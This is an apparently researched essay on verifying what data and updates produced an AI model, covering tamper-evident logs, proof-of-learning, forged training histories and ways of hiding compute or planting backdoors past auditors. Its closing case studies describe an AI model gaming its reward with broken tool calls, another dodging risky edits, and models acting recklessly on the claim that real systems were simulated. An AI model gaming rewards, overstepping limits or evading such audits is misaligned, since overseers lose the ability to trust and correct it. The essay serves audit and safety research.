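A public log may also close before anyone audits the run. Aas (2025) announced in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would shut down its older logs on 28 February 2026. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, periodically freezes its logs and starts new ones. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* advises users to save the inclusion proof they receive on upload, and adds that the log does not store the signed statements. The developer should therefore archive each root with its signature, timestamp and inclusion proof, which together take a few kilobytes.

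### A training ledger

In *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026) combine these tools in a ledger for data sellers who want to show which data went into a model. Before training, the software computes a Merkle root over the list of document identifiers and a commitment to the starting weights. After each step or checkpoint, it adds an entry to a hash chain with the step number, the documents in the batch, the test results and a commitment to the new weights.

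An auditor recomputes the root from the identifiers, replays the chain, compares the first and last weights with the claimed models, and checks that the recorded results agree with one another.

The design needs two changes for generated environments. First, it commits to the dataset before training, when no episodes exist yet, so each log entry needs to include the root of the episodes so far. Second, its dataset root covers identifiers instead of contents, so somebody could rewrite the prompt of episode 417,203 without changing the root. The tree should contain hashes of whole episode records, which in turn contain the hashes of the videos, models and judge prompts.

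Xu and colleagues work with a very small model. They write its weights out as text, rounded to eight decimal places, and hash the text. For a model with billions of weights, hashing the weights file directly is easier and also catches changes that the rounding would hide.

Other systems anchor their records on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that publishes a single root for each batch of log entries. The entries stay in ordinary storage, which grows with the number of events.

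### Signed statements for a world-model release

The ledger records what happened during the run, but not how the world model was built. Software companies already sign statements about how they built a program, and the same format suits a model. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a statement in the in-toto format names one or more subjects, a type of claim, and the claim itself. SLSA, a framework for secure software builds, uses that format to record how a file was built. For wm-3.3, such a statement could contain the following:

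| Part of the statement | Content for wm-3.3 |
|---|---|
| Subject | names and hashes of the weights, decoder and prompt-reading component |
| Builder | the system that ran the training |
| Build definition and parameters | commit of the training script, launch command, settings |
| Dependencies | hashes of wm-3.2, the training videos and the container image |
| Signature | the builder's, with a timestamp and an entry in a public log |

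A simpler option is model signing, which covers only the hashes of the files in a model's folder. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but checking the signature at download is still a manual step. Training software should check the signature automatically and not start if the check fails.

Even a valid signature may not cover the model that generated the worlds. If the server compresses the weights to a shorter number format after loading them, it runs a model that nobody signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes this problem in language models. The statement for wm-3.3 should therefore list the compressed file as a separate subject.

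*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) warns that a build record, though strong evidence of which file came from which process, does not show that the system is safe or that a person with the right authority approved it.

### What the evidence proves

A signed and timestamped root proves that each record under it existed, in exactly that form, by the time of its timestamp. But the developer could have written the record weeks after the episode, just before publishing the root. To rule this out, the software can copy a public value that nobody could have known earlier, such as the latest root of a busy public log, into each batch's first record. The record must then date from between the publication of that value and the timestamp.

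The root does not prove that a record was true when the software wrote it, or that the log is complete. If the judge gave a score of 46 but the software logged 52, whether through a fault or by design, the tree will preserve the 52. If an episode was never logged, the tree has no hash for it, and every proof for the remaining episodes still works.

### Episodes that never reach the log

The simplest defence against omission is to publish each batch's root before the update that uses it. For update 418, for example, the software collects the records, submits the new root, waits for the inclusion proof, and only then changes the weights. Sigstore's log responds within a few seconds, a negligible delay at ten updates a day. Once the root is published, the developer can no longer remove an episode in response to how the agent turned out.

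The developer can still remove episodes before publishing the root, for example by running 1,300 and keeping the 1,000 that look best. To prevent this, the developer can also commit to the episode numbers, prompts and seeds before the batch starts. Every planned episode then needs an entry, even if it crashed or a filter rejected it, and gaps in the numbering are visible. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking training, similarly fixes the random seeds, data order and learning-rate schedule before the first step.

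A developer could rehearse the batch in secret and commit only to prompts and seeds that gave good results. Deriving the seeds from a public random value that appears after the developer fixes the prompts prevents an exact rehearsal. The developer could still rehearse with other seeds to learn which prompts tend to go badly. They could also report an episode that went badly as a crash, though an unusual number of crashes in one update would be noticeable.

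An auditor should choose test worlds and sample episodes only after the developer has committed to the log and the final weights. A dishonest developer who knows the test in advance can prepare a model or dataset that passes it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several published methods for proving properties of a model without revealing it. Most either did not specify when the developer learns the audit data or required trusting the developer's training data or model.

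None of these measures reveals an extra update made secretly between two logged ones. Detecting one requires checking the computation itself, as proof-of-learning and *Training Witnesses* (2026) try to do.

Another defence is to check the log against hardware use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) uses the term compute accounting for showing that a developer's declared workloads add up to the full capacity of its data centres. Suppose the log of the invented run accounts for 50,000 accelerator-hours, but the cloud provider's bill shows 51,000. The unlogged 1,000 hours are only about 2% of the total, but at one accelerator-hour per hour of video, they would be enough to generate 30,000 two-minute episodes.

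The developer could also widen the gap by overstating how much compute each episode uses. Declaring 1.1 accelerator-hours per hour of video instead of 1.0 would hide about 3,333 accelerator-hours, enough for 100,000 episodes. An auditor can catch this by running some episodes on the same type of chip and timing them. The total would still omit work on chips that the auditor doesn't know about.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to find hidden training runs on known chips. Each chip would save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. The developer would have to produce a training history that explains every hash. To have a 90% chance of catching a run as large as the one that trained Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, inspectors would need to examine 132 chips a year if the developer owned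 1,000, and about 13,300 if it owned 100,000. Smaller runs need more inspections. The invented run uses about 2,100 chip-days, less than the smallest run in the paper's estimates, and most of that is for generating video, not training. The proposal also exempts some chips, because software cannot yet reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing.

Chips that sign a certificate for every job would make it harder to omit a job, and a secure start-up process might stop the chip's owner from deleting certificates. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judges that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a serious attack. For the invented run, the provider's bill is probably the best independent evidence available now.

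### Confidential records and deleted data

Developers will rarely want to publish their prompts, and a plain hash does not always hide the value that was hashed. For example, a raw reward is a whole number from 0 to 100, so anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. Combining each value with a long random number, called a nonce, before hashing makes guessing infeasible. The resulting hash is called a commitment. It hides the value until the developer reveals it together with the nonce, and it prevents the developer from substituting a different value.

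If the software commits to each of the 18 fields in an episode record separately, the developer can show an auditor the reward and the world-model version while keeping the prompt private. A 32-byte nonce for each field adds 576 bytes per episode. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024) applies commitments to models trained on confidential data. Each data owner commits to its dataset, and the protocol also commits to the model and the randomness used in training, so later audits can refer to these fixed commitments.

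Commitments are of little use once the data behind them are gone. In the invented run, the developer deletes most lossless video after 14 days. The frame hashes stay in the log, but for roughly 920,000 episodes an auditor can check them only if the world model regenerates the frames exactly. The lossy videos can still be checked if the log also contains their hashes. If the developer loses a nonce, even a record that survives can no longer be matched to its commitment.

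Deletion also lets a dishonest developer remove an awkward video and claim that it expired under the retention rules. To guard against this, the developer can commit to the rules before the run and log each deletion with its date and reason. It can also choose the random sample of 30,000 episodes using a public random value that appears after each batch's root, so the auditor can independently work out the full list and ask for every video on it.

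## Checking that the logged experience produced the model

Suppose the developer of the invented run has timestamped every root, and the last entry in the log contains the hash of the final weights. The auditor knows that nobody has edited the log since. But the developer could have trained the agent elsewhere, in worlds it does not want to declare, and entered that agent's hash at the end of a log from a different run. To rule this out, somebody has to check that training on the 1,000 logged batches produces these weights.

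Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original training, so researchers have looked for ways to repeat only a small part of it or to find traces that training leaves in the weights.

### Repeating selected updates

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed such a check mainly for ownership disputes. If a thief copies a model and claims to have trained it, only the real owner can produce the training history. The party claiming the history is called the prover, and the party checking it is called the verifier.

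The prover records the weights at regular intervals, a list of the data used in each update, hashes of those data, and the training settings, including the learning rate, which scales how far each update moves the weights. The prover encrypts the record for the verifier, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp, so that a thief can neither copy it nor claim to have published it first.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023), a paper about privacy attacks on models, gives a compact definition. If the prover saves the weights after every update, the record is valid when

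d(θₖ₊₁, U(θₖ, Bₖ)) ≤ δ for every k,

where θ, B and U again stand for the weights, the batch and the learning algorithm. The distance d between two sets of weights can be the square root of the summed squared differences. The tolerance δ allows for small numerical errors.

The verifier does not check every k. In the procedure that Jia and colleagues propose, the verifier

1. checks the starting weights, either with a statistical test of whether they look random in the claimed way or, if they came from an earlier model, by asking for that model's own proof;
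2. measures how far the weights moved between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints;
3. picks the few largest movements in each epoch (one pass through the dataset), repeats the updates between those checkpoints from the recorded data, and compares the results with the saved weights;
4. rejects the proof if any distance exceeds δ.

Honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who splices two training histories together leaves a large gap, so the verifier checks the largest changes first. If an epoch has 1,000 updates and the verifier repeats five segments of ten updates each, it redoes 5% of that epoch's training.

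The main storage cost is the checkpoints. Suppose the policy in the invented run has 2 billion weights, and each checkpoint also includes the optimizer state, the running averages that many learning algorithms keep for every weight. At three 4-byte numbers per weight, a checkpoint takes up 24 GB. Saving one for each of the run's 1,000 updates would take 24 TB, or about $320 a year at Google Cloud's Archive rate. If anyone plans to check the run, saving a checkpoint only every 50th update, as the developers in the example do, isn't worth the small reduction in cost.

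### Why repeated updates rarely match exactly

The tolerance is necessary because a verifier with different hardware or software will usually get slightly different weights. The differences come mainly from rounding and the order of additions, which also make a regenerated video drift. The error builds up between checkpoints, so longer intervals require a looser tolerance. Jia and colleagues recommend calibrating δ before the check, because it depends on the hardware, the model, the data and the settings.

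Differences between repeated training runs can disappear on identical hardware. In a small test in *Training Witnesses*, a language model trained twice on the same machines had exactly the same losses both times.

A tiny error can do more damage in reinforcement learning than in training on a fixed dataset, where a repeated run reads the same data even after its weights have drifted. A drifted policy may choose a different action, which leads to a different episode and a different batch, so rerunning from the first seed would soon produce a different training history. The verifier therefore has to start each check from a saved checkpoint and feed in the stored batch. If only lossy video survives, the tolerance δ has to cover the compression error as well.

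Normal numerical errors are small compared with the differences between separate runs. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, trained a small image classifier many times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final weights from two runs were about 71 apart on average, although each set was only about 55 from zero. So matching weights are strong evidence of a shared history, unless someone constructed the match.

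### Forged histories

Constructing a match turned out to be easy. Fang and colleagues, who include most of the method's inventors, found attacks that exploit both the tolerance and the choice of which updates to check.

The first attack needs no training. Suppose the distance from the random starting weights to a stolen model is 1 and the tolerance on the same scale is 0.008, the value used in the tests. The forger draws a straight line between the two and reports 1,000 equally spaced points on it as checkpoints, each 0.001 from the next. The forger then claims to have trained on arbitrary data with a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier repeats the updates, the weights hardly move, so they stay about 0.001 from the next reported checkpoint, well within the tolerance. In tests with two image classifiers, these forged proofs passed even when the verifier checked every update.

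The other attack works because a verifier who always checks the largest updates is predictable. For each epoch, the forger computes a few genuine updates with a high learning rate and fills the remaining steps with points on a line, so the verifier selects exactly the genuine updates. This worked every time with five checks per epoch, but it would have failed if the verifier had checked more updates than the forger expected.

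Fang and colleagues also re-examined another group's earlier attack, which altered the training data until the updates almost vanished. The attack failed when they made both the checkpoint interval and the tolerance ten times smaller. The earlier group had assumed that the forger could choose these settings. In the invented run the developer does choose the interval, so an auditor who intends to use this method should agree on the settings with the developer before the run.

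A better tolerance depends on how far the weights moved. Fang and colleagues set it to the smaller of the reported movement and the recomputed one. In the straight-line forgery, the recomputed movement is almost zero, so the tolerance is too, and the verifier rejects a difference of 0.001. This rule stopped all the attacks known at the time, but Fang and colleagues could not prove that it is the best rule or that no new attack will beat it. Nobody knows how to choose a few updates whose validity guarantees that of the rest. The verifier can instead choose updates at random after the prover has committed to the record, which gives it a probability of catching a forgery but no guarantee.

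### Proving which data trained the model

Jia and colleagues want forging a training history to take at least as much compute as training. That is enough to deter a thief, but a developer with something to hide might be willing to use more. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* therefore defines a harder problem, in which the prover knows the true history and may use more compute to invent a false one than the original run used. For example, the prover could report a long run as several short ones, each "starting" where the previous one ended. The paper's remedy is to require every run to start from weights that a known random generator produces from a short seed.

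In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a valid protocol for verifying training data as one in which the verifier almost always accepts a truthful account of the data. The verifier must also almost always reject any account that names a different dataset, whatever feasible computation the prover used to produce it. Their own tools are heuristics, and they do not claim that these tools meet the standard.

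One tool ties the random choices in training to the data. The developer hashes every item in the dataset and calculates

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r),

where the d's are the items, r is a random number that the developer picks, and H and ‖ have the same meanings as in a hash chain. The seed s then determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one item produces an unrelated order, so a false dataset would have to lead to the same final weights in an order that the developer did not choose. This also makes it hard to craft items that push the weights in a particular direction, because the developer doesn't know what the weights will be when an item's turn comes.

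The other tool uses the fact that models briefly memorise what they have just learned. For an item d, Choi and colleagues calculate

M(d) = (average loss on held-out data) − (loss on d),

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts. In their experiments on language models, M peaked at the checkpoint right after the model had trained on the item and then faded. A verifier can therefore test whether each checkpoint remembers the data it supposedly just learned. Checkpoints on a straight line between two real ones show no such memory, so this test catches the cheap forgery above. With 1% of the data, it costs about 1.3% as much as the training.

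The memory test cannot reveal undeclared data, because the verifier does not know which items to test. Choi and colleagues simulated undeclared data by adding 5% computer code to one segment of a run on web text. The weights moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning the segment on the declared data gave clearly different weights. They acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few segments would escape notice. That would be enough to plant some backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers.

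### Data that do not exist yet

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* has the same difficulty. It proposes that developers commit to their data before training, but says it is "not obvious" how to extend this to online reinforcement learning. In the invented run, the batch for update 418 depends on the policy produced by update 417, so a seed chosen at the start cannot depend on the whole dataset.

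For data that arrive in portions, Choi and colleagues suggest deriving a new seed from each portion. Each batch of 1,000 episodes could count as a portion, but this would restore little of the protection. If an update averages over the whole batch, the order of the episodes makes no difference apart from rounding. The developer also knows the current weights while creating the batch, and could select or fabricate episodes that move the weights in a desired direction. Committing to prompts and seeds beforehand makes selecting episodes harder. The memory test would also have to change, because an update makes some of the actions in its batch less likely.

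Reinforcement learning allows a check that a fixed dataset does not. The actions in each batch must be ones the current policy would have chosen, so the verifier can compare the policy's action probabilities with the logged ones, as in a regeneration test. Recordings of a different agent would probably fail this check.

### Weight sketches and random replays

*Training Witnesses*, published in September 2026, moves most of the checking to the developer's own machines. A recording program runs alongside the training and adds an entry to a signed hash chain for every update. Before the update, the program records a sketch of the weights, a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the batch. Afterward, it adds the new sketch and the new state hash. It then derives a random number from everything recorded so far and repeats the update if the number is below 0.01. The trainer cannot predict which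 updates the program will repeat, because each draw depends on a result that the trainer must submit first.

In a replay, the program compares the new sketch and the whole optimizer state with the recorded ones. It also picks one weight at random and logs both its new and recorded values. An outside verifier later checks the signatures, links, random draws and recorded replays, and tests whether the final weights match the chain. The verifier can read the record as a stream without storing all of it.

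Hashing billions of weights after every update would be slow, so the program hashes a smaller sketch of them, which it computes by multiplying each row of each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns. For example, if a row of weights is (3, 0, 6) and the random matrix has the single column (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), the sketch is 1 + 0 + 4 = 5. Raising the first weight to 4 changes the sketch to 5.33. Someone who wanted to tamper with the row and keep the sketch at 5 would have to alter at least two weights, for example by adding 2 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second. In general, with l columns, a change that leaves the sketch the same must alter at least l + 1 weights in some row.

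The batch gets one hash that commits to the whole batch and a set of rolling hashes, one for every run of tokens of a fixed length. A verifier can use the rolling hashes to check whether the declared training data included a particular passage. This would suit text environments, where someone might ask whether an agent ever saw the answers to a benchmark. It would be of little use for video, because two recordings of the same room rarely contain exactly the same numbers.

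The software compiles the program that computes the updates and exports it without access to outside information. It also measures the program's size, because a large enough program could contain undeclared training data.

An honest run always passes, but the guaranteed chance of catching a dishonest one depends on the type of cheating. Training on undeclared data normally changes the optimizer state, so replaying the update exposes it. Each false update has a 1% chance of being replayed. Cheating is much harder to detect if someone alters the weights directly, keeps the optimizer state correct and hides the change from the sketch. If such a change affects 21 of 2 billion weights, the one weight that a replay samples has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being among them. Because only 1% of updates are replayed, the guaranteed chance of detection is about 1 in 10 billion.

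Reassurance about such changes comes from experiments. In one, the researchers tried to alter the behaviour of a model with 100 million weights on chosen sequences while keeping the sketch the same. The sketch detected every attempt they report. They also found that undeclared, missing or substituted training data would almost certainly be detected if there was enough of it for a known poisoning attack.

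The assumptions are demanding. The recording program runs on the developer's computer, yet the developer must not be able to alter it or copy its secret keys. The practical version relies on scrambling the program's code to prevent this. In an informal test, the researchers gave the AI model Kimi K3 eight hours to forge a record, and it failed, but there has been no full professional security audit. The verifier also needs the starting weights, and an abandoned run must count as failed, because a developer could otherwise keep restarting until the random draws were favourable. Large training runs also crash by accident, so a real scheme would need a rule for restarts.

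When 1% of updates were replayed, a language model with 2.02 billion weights took at most 19% longer to train on two GPUs and used at most 11% more GPU memory. In the invented run, much of the computing goes into generating worlds, so if updates account for a fifth of the total, spending 19% more time on them adds about 4% to the run.

### The chance of catching a false update

If a verifier rechecks each update independently with probability q, and a recheck always exposes a false update, the formula for finding a rare episode in a random sample also gives the chance of catching at least one of n false updates:

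1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| False updates | 1% rechecked | 5% rechecked | 10% rechecked | 25% rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% | 94% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Rechecking 1% of updates works much better for language models than for the invented run. The largest language model that Choi and colleagues trained themselves took 18,000 updates. If 1% of those were false, rechecking 1% of all updates would catch at least one of the 180 false ones with a probability of 84%. In a run of 1,000 updates, 1% is only ten false updates, and the probability falls to 10%. Reinforcement learning runs made up of a few very large updates need a higher rate.

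If a recheck exposes a false update only with probability r, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − qr)ⁿ. At a recheck rate of 10% and r = 0.5, the chance of catching at least one of ten false updates falls from 65% to 40%.

The chance of catching false updates also depends on how they are distributed. With a checkpoint every 50 updates, the invented run has 20 segments. If all ten false updates are in one segment, a verifier who repeats two segments has a 10% chance of catching them. Saving the weights after every update lets the verifier spread 100 rechecks across the run, which raises the chance to 65%.

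The retention scheme also limits how much an auditor can recheck, because after 14 days exact frames survive for only ten complete batches, or at most 1% of the updates. Keeping 100 batches would cost about $2,100 a year instead of $210. The developer should not learn which batches to keep until it has committed to the weights they produced. Rechecking during the run avoids this limit because every batch is still available.

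### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets a prover convince a verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs. Proving every update this way would remove the need for tolerances and random sampling, and let the developer keep the weights and data secret. *Training Witnesses* cites one such method, zkDL, which needs less than a second per update for a network with 10 million weights, but describes these methods as usually too slow to be practical.

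Proving time grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. A policy with 2 billion weights is 200 times larger than the model behind the one-second figure. Suppose that figure covers a batch of 100 inputs. An update in the invented run covers 2.88 million frames, 28,800 times as many. If proving time grows in proportion to both, proving a single update would take 5.76 million seconds, or 67 days. Even if this estimate is 100 times too high, proving all 1,000 updates would take nearly two years on that hardware.

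| Method | Extra cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | the share of updates that the verifier repeats | image classifiers |
| Choi and colleagues | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments | language models of up to about 1 billion weights |
| *Training Witnesses* | at most 19% more time and 11% more memory | language models of up to 2.02 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | up to a second per update at 10 million weights | small networks |

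Where secrecy is the only obstacle, a shared computer is a cheaper solution. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes a cluster that the developer and verifier both trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first hands over only hashes of the data and weights, then loads the originals onto the cluster for the check, and the verifier sees whether the check succeeded.

None of these papers reports a test on reinforcement learning. *Training Witnesses* comes closest in principle, because its method works for any update that depends only on the weights, the optimizer state and the batch. Updates like those in the invented run qualify if the batch includes the rewards and the logged action probabilities. But the recording program would confirm only what the learning algorithm did with the batch.

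### Did the stated world model draw the frames?

With a generated environment, the developer also claims that the frames in the batch came from a particular world model. If a developer secretly trained a world model on video from inside its customers' warehouses, had the agent practise in the worlds it generated, and logged those worlds as coming from wm-3.2, all the checks so far would still succeed. The stored frames would be the ones the policy saw, the actions would be its own, and every update would give the recorded weights.

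To catch this, the verifier has to run wm-3.2 on the logged prompt, seed and actions and compare the result with the stored frames. If the frames match exactly, the claim is very probably true. If the verifier has to allow for hardware differences, a developer could exploit the tolerance, as Fang and colleagues found for weights. With a tolerance of 3 grey levels, a developer could add a faint pattern of 2 grey levels to the frames and train the policy to react to it. Such a pattern could serve as a backdoor trigger, though this is an extrapolation from attacks on weights.

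The tolerance can be much tighter if the verifier regenerates the video in short segments rather than a whole episode at once. For each segment, the verifier gives the world model the stored frames up to that point, has it generate the next half-second, and compares the result with the recording. Errors then have no time to build up. In the GPU comparison by Sundar and colleagues, a tolerance of 1 would have been enough for the first half-second. If the model works from latents, the developer has to store those too.

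Checking single chunks also spreads the effort over more episodes. The regeneration test repeats 1,000 whole episodes, or 0.1% of the run, and would catch a group of ten false episodes only 1% of the time. The same amount of generated video would cover one random half-second in each of 240,000 episodes, or 24% of the episodes in the run. If every half-second of the ten false episodes is false, the chance of catching at least one rises to 94%. The real sample would be somewhat smaller because the model has to process the earlier frames before generating the next ones. A developer who falsified only one half-second per episode would be much harder to catch.

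The rewards need a similar check, where the verifier gives the stored frames to judge-2 and compares the scores. The starting weights of the policy, the world model and the judge also have their own histories. Jia and colleagues point out that when one proof relies on another, the probabilities of passing multiply. If an honest developer passes each of three proofs 98% of the time, all three pass only 94% of the time, so longer chains produce more false alarms.

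A customer who rents the world model can't run any of these checks on the frames. The provider could instead sign the hash of each video, together with the model version and the prompt, before sending it. The auditor would have to trust the provider's statement, but the customer couldn't substitute other frames without forging the signature.

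## Tracing a behaviour back through training records

A log can pass every check and still not help explain why an agent behaves as it does. Real investigations are the best test of which records matter, because the investigators had to work with whatever their companies had kept. The most detailed public account of such an investigation is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

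### The goblins in ChatGPT

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few replies asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't look alarming at the time, but a few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more often, and OpenAI looked into it again.

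ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions to the model's prompt. The instructions for the "Nerdy" personality called for playful language. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per reply in Nerdy replies as in others: (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78.

The instructions explained some of this, but the habit had grown from one model to the next, so the researchers suspected training. They used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. An unbiased reward would do so in about half. OpenAI doesn't give the number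 of datasets or the size of the differences, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

The reward also didn't explain the goblins in other replies, because it applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt. The researchers tracked the words during training with and without that prompt. Mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in both, which suggests that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy prompt.

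Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, may have helped the behaviour spread, because earlier models write some of the examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

By the time the researchers found the cause, GPT-5.5 was already in training. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. As a stopgap, the company instructed the model in Codex to avoid them. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres,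 pigeons" and makes an exception for relevant mentions.

| Finding | Records it needed | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Creature words rose after GPT-5.1 | dated replies labelled by model, including some from before the launch | anecdotes from users |
| Most goblins were in Nerdy replies | the personality setting stored with each reply | a general rise with no obvious place to look |
| One reward favoured creatures | full text of training outputs, grouped by task, with a separate score for each reward signal | a total score in which other signals could mask this one |
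| The habit spread beyond Nerdy | the prompt and training step of each output | no way to distinguish spreading from a second cause |
| Fine-tuning data contained the words | the text of each example, and ideally the model that wrote it | a suspicion about reused outputs |

The last row is probably the weakest part of the account. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the fine-tuning examples came from models trained with the Nerdy reward, or any experiment that repeated the training without that reward. The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong but correlational. A lineage query on the reward signal could not have kept the habit out of GPT-5.5, because nobody suspected the reward when that model's training began. It would, however, show which other models might have inherited the habit.

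### Broken tool calls and excuses about simulations

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on real users' reactions and releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two unwanted behaviours that the team traced to the reward. In one case, Cursor's software used to discard any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

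Broken calls probably became more common because they were discarded from training and so had no effect on the weights, while honest attempts that failed earned a negative reward. The negative rewards made honest attempts less likely, which in turn made broken calls more likely. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. An archive that left out rejected episodes would have contained no broken calls.

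The other habit was asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward came from the edits, and the model lost no reward for code it didn't write. The developers were monitoring the share of replies with edits, noticed it falling, and changed the reward.

A much larger investigation ended without a clear answer. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary. The researchers searched the model's training for the origin of this biased reasoning.

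According to labels assigned by language models, in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it on the grounds that the website or application was fake. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks that involved operating graphical interfaces. Some of the tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried guessing passwords or inventing data instead.

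The trend over training suggests that this was not a cause, although it looks like one. In the affected group of tasks, the rate of these excuses fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Goblins, by contrast, became more common as training went on, as one would expect of something the reward favoured. Anthropic concluded that its environments did not obviously encourage the excuses, and it found no single root cause.

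An experiment gave firmer evidence that "alignment environments", such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure, reduce biased reasoning. Starting from a checkpoint midway through training, the researchers trained a second copy of the model with more of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, biased reasoning averaged 5.2 at the starting checkpoint, 4.1 in the finished Mythos 5 and 2.8 in the second copy. The company had also trained an earlier version of Mythos 5 with a few such environments, but it released a version without them, which it now calls a mistake. Comparing those two versions could not isolate the effect of the environments because the versions also differed in a penalty for unnecessary questions.

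The researchers also tried the opposite, adding a suspected cause. They trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on environments that encourage reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task as intended). In a simplified simulation of another company's security incident, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the released models did. This shows that flawed environments can cause harmful behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't explain what Mythos 5 did.

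Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the faulty tasks. As with prompt templates, the archive should keep the old versions.

### Estimating which episodes mattered

In all these cases the investigators compared large groups of outputs. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. The most direct definition is the effect of leaving one example out,

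influence(z) = f(θ₋z) − f(θ),

where z is the example, θ is the final weights, θ₋z is the final weights after training without z, and f measures the behaviour. If an agent stops short of its target in 18% of tests, and in 17.9% after training without a certain episode, that episode's influence is −0.1 points.

Nobody can repeat a run a million times, so researchers use gradients instead. A gradient has one number per weight and gives the direction in which a small change to the weights increases some quantity the most. Suppose a model has two weights, an episode pushes them in the direction (2, −1), and the gradient of the behaviour's likelihood is (3, 1). The dot product is 2 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = 5, which is positive, so the episode made the behaviour more likely. An episode that pushes in the direction (−1, 2) scores −1, so it made the behaviour slightly less likely.

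*A Snapshot of Influence* (2025), presented as the first study of data attribution for online reinforcement learning, scores records from the most recent batch in this way. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores each episode against the gradient of a set of good example answers and deletes episodes with negative scores before the update. Language models trained this way did significantly better in 36 of 45 comparisons with other training methods. A developer who does this should log the scores, because they are another filter on the training data.

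Scoring took an average of 0.12 seconds per episode with a model of about a billion weights. At that speed, a million episodes would take 33 hours. The two-minute videos in the invented run would take much longer to score, since the policy has 2 billion weights and each episode has 2,880 frames. Storing the gradients is also a problem, because each takes up 8 GB at 4 bytes per weight. Researchers therefore compress each one into a sketch. With 65,536 numbers per episode, the whole run's sketches would take up 262 GB, which costs under $4 a year to store in Google Cloud's Archive class.

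A score for one batch can be misleading, because an episode also affects what the agent does later. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give examples from a game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. Some experiences that stabilised the lander looked harmful when judged only by their immediate effect, but they helped in the long run. Their method tracks an example's effect through all later updates, including how it changes the episodes the agent later produces. To test it, they removed groups of training data, retrained, and compared the real effects with the predicted ones. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing, was 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, a simpler gradient method. All these values are low, and the test covered only two consecutive rounds of training, whereas the invented run has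 1,000.

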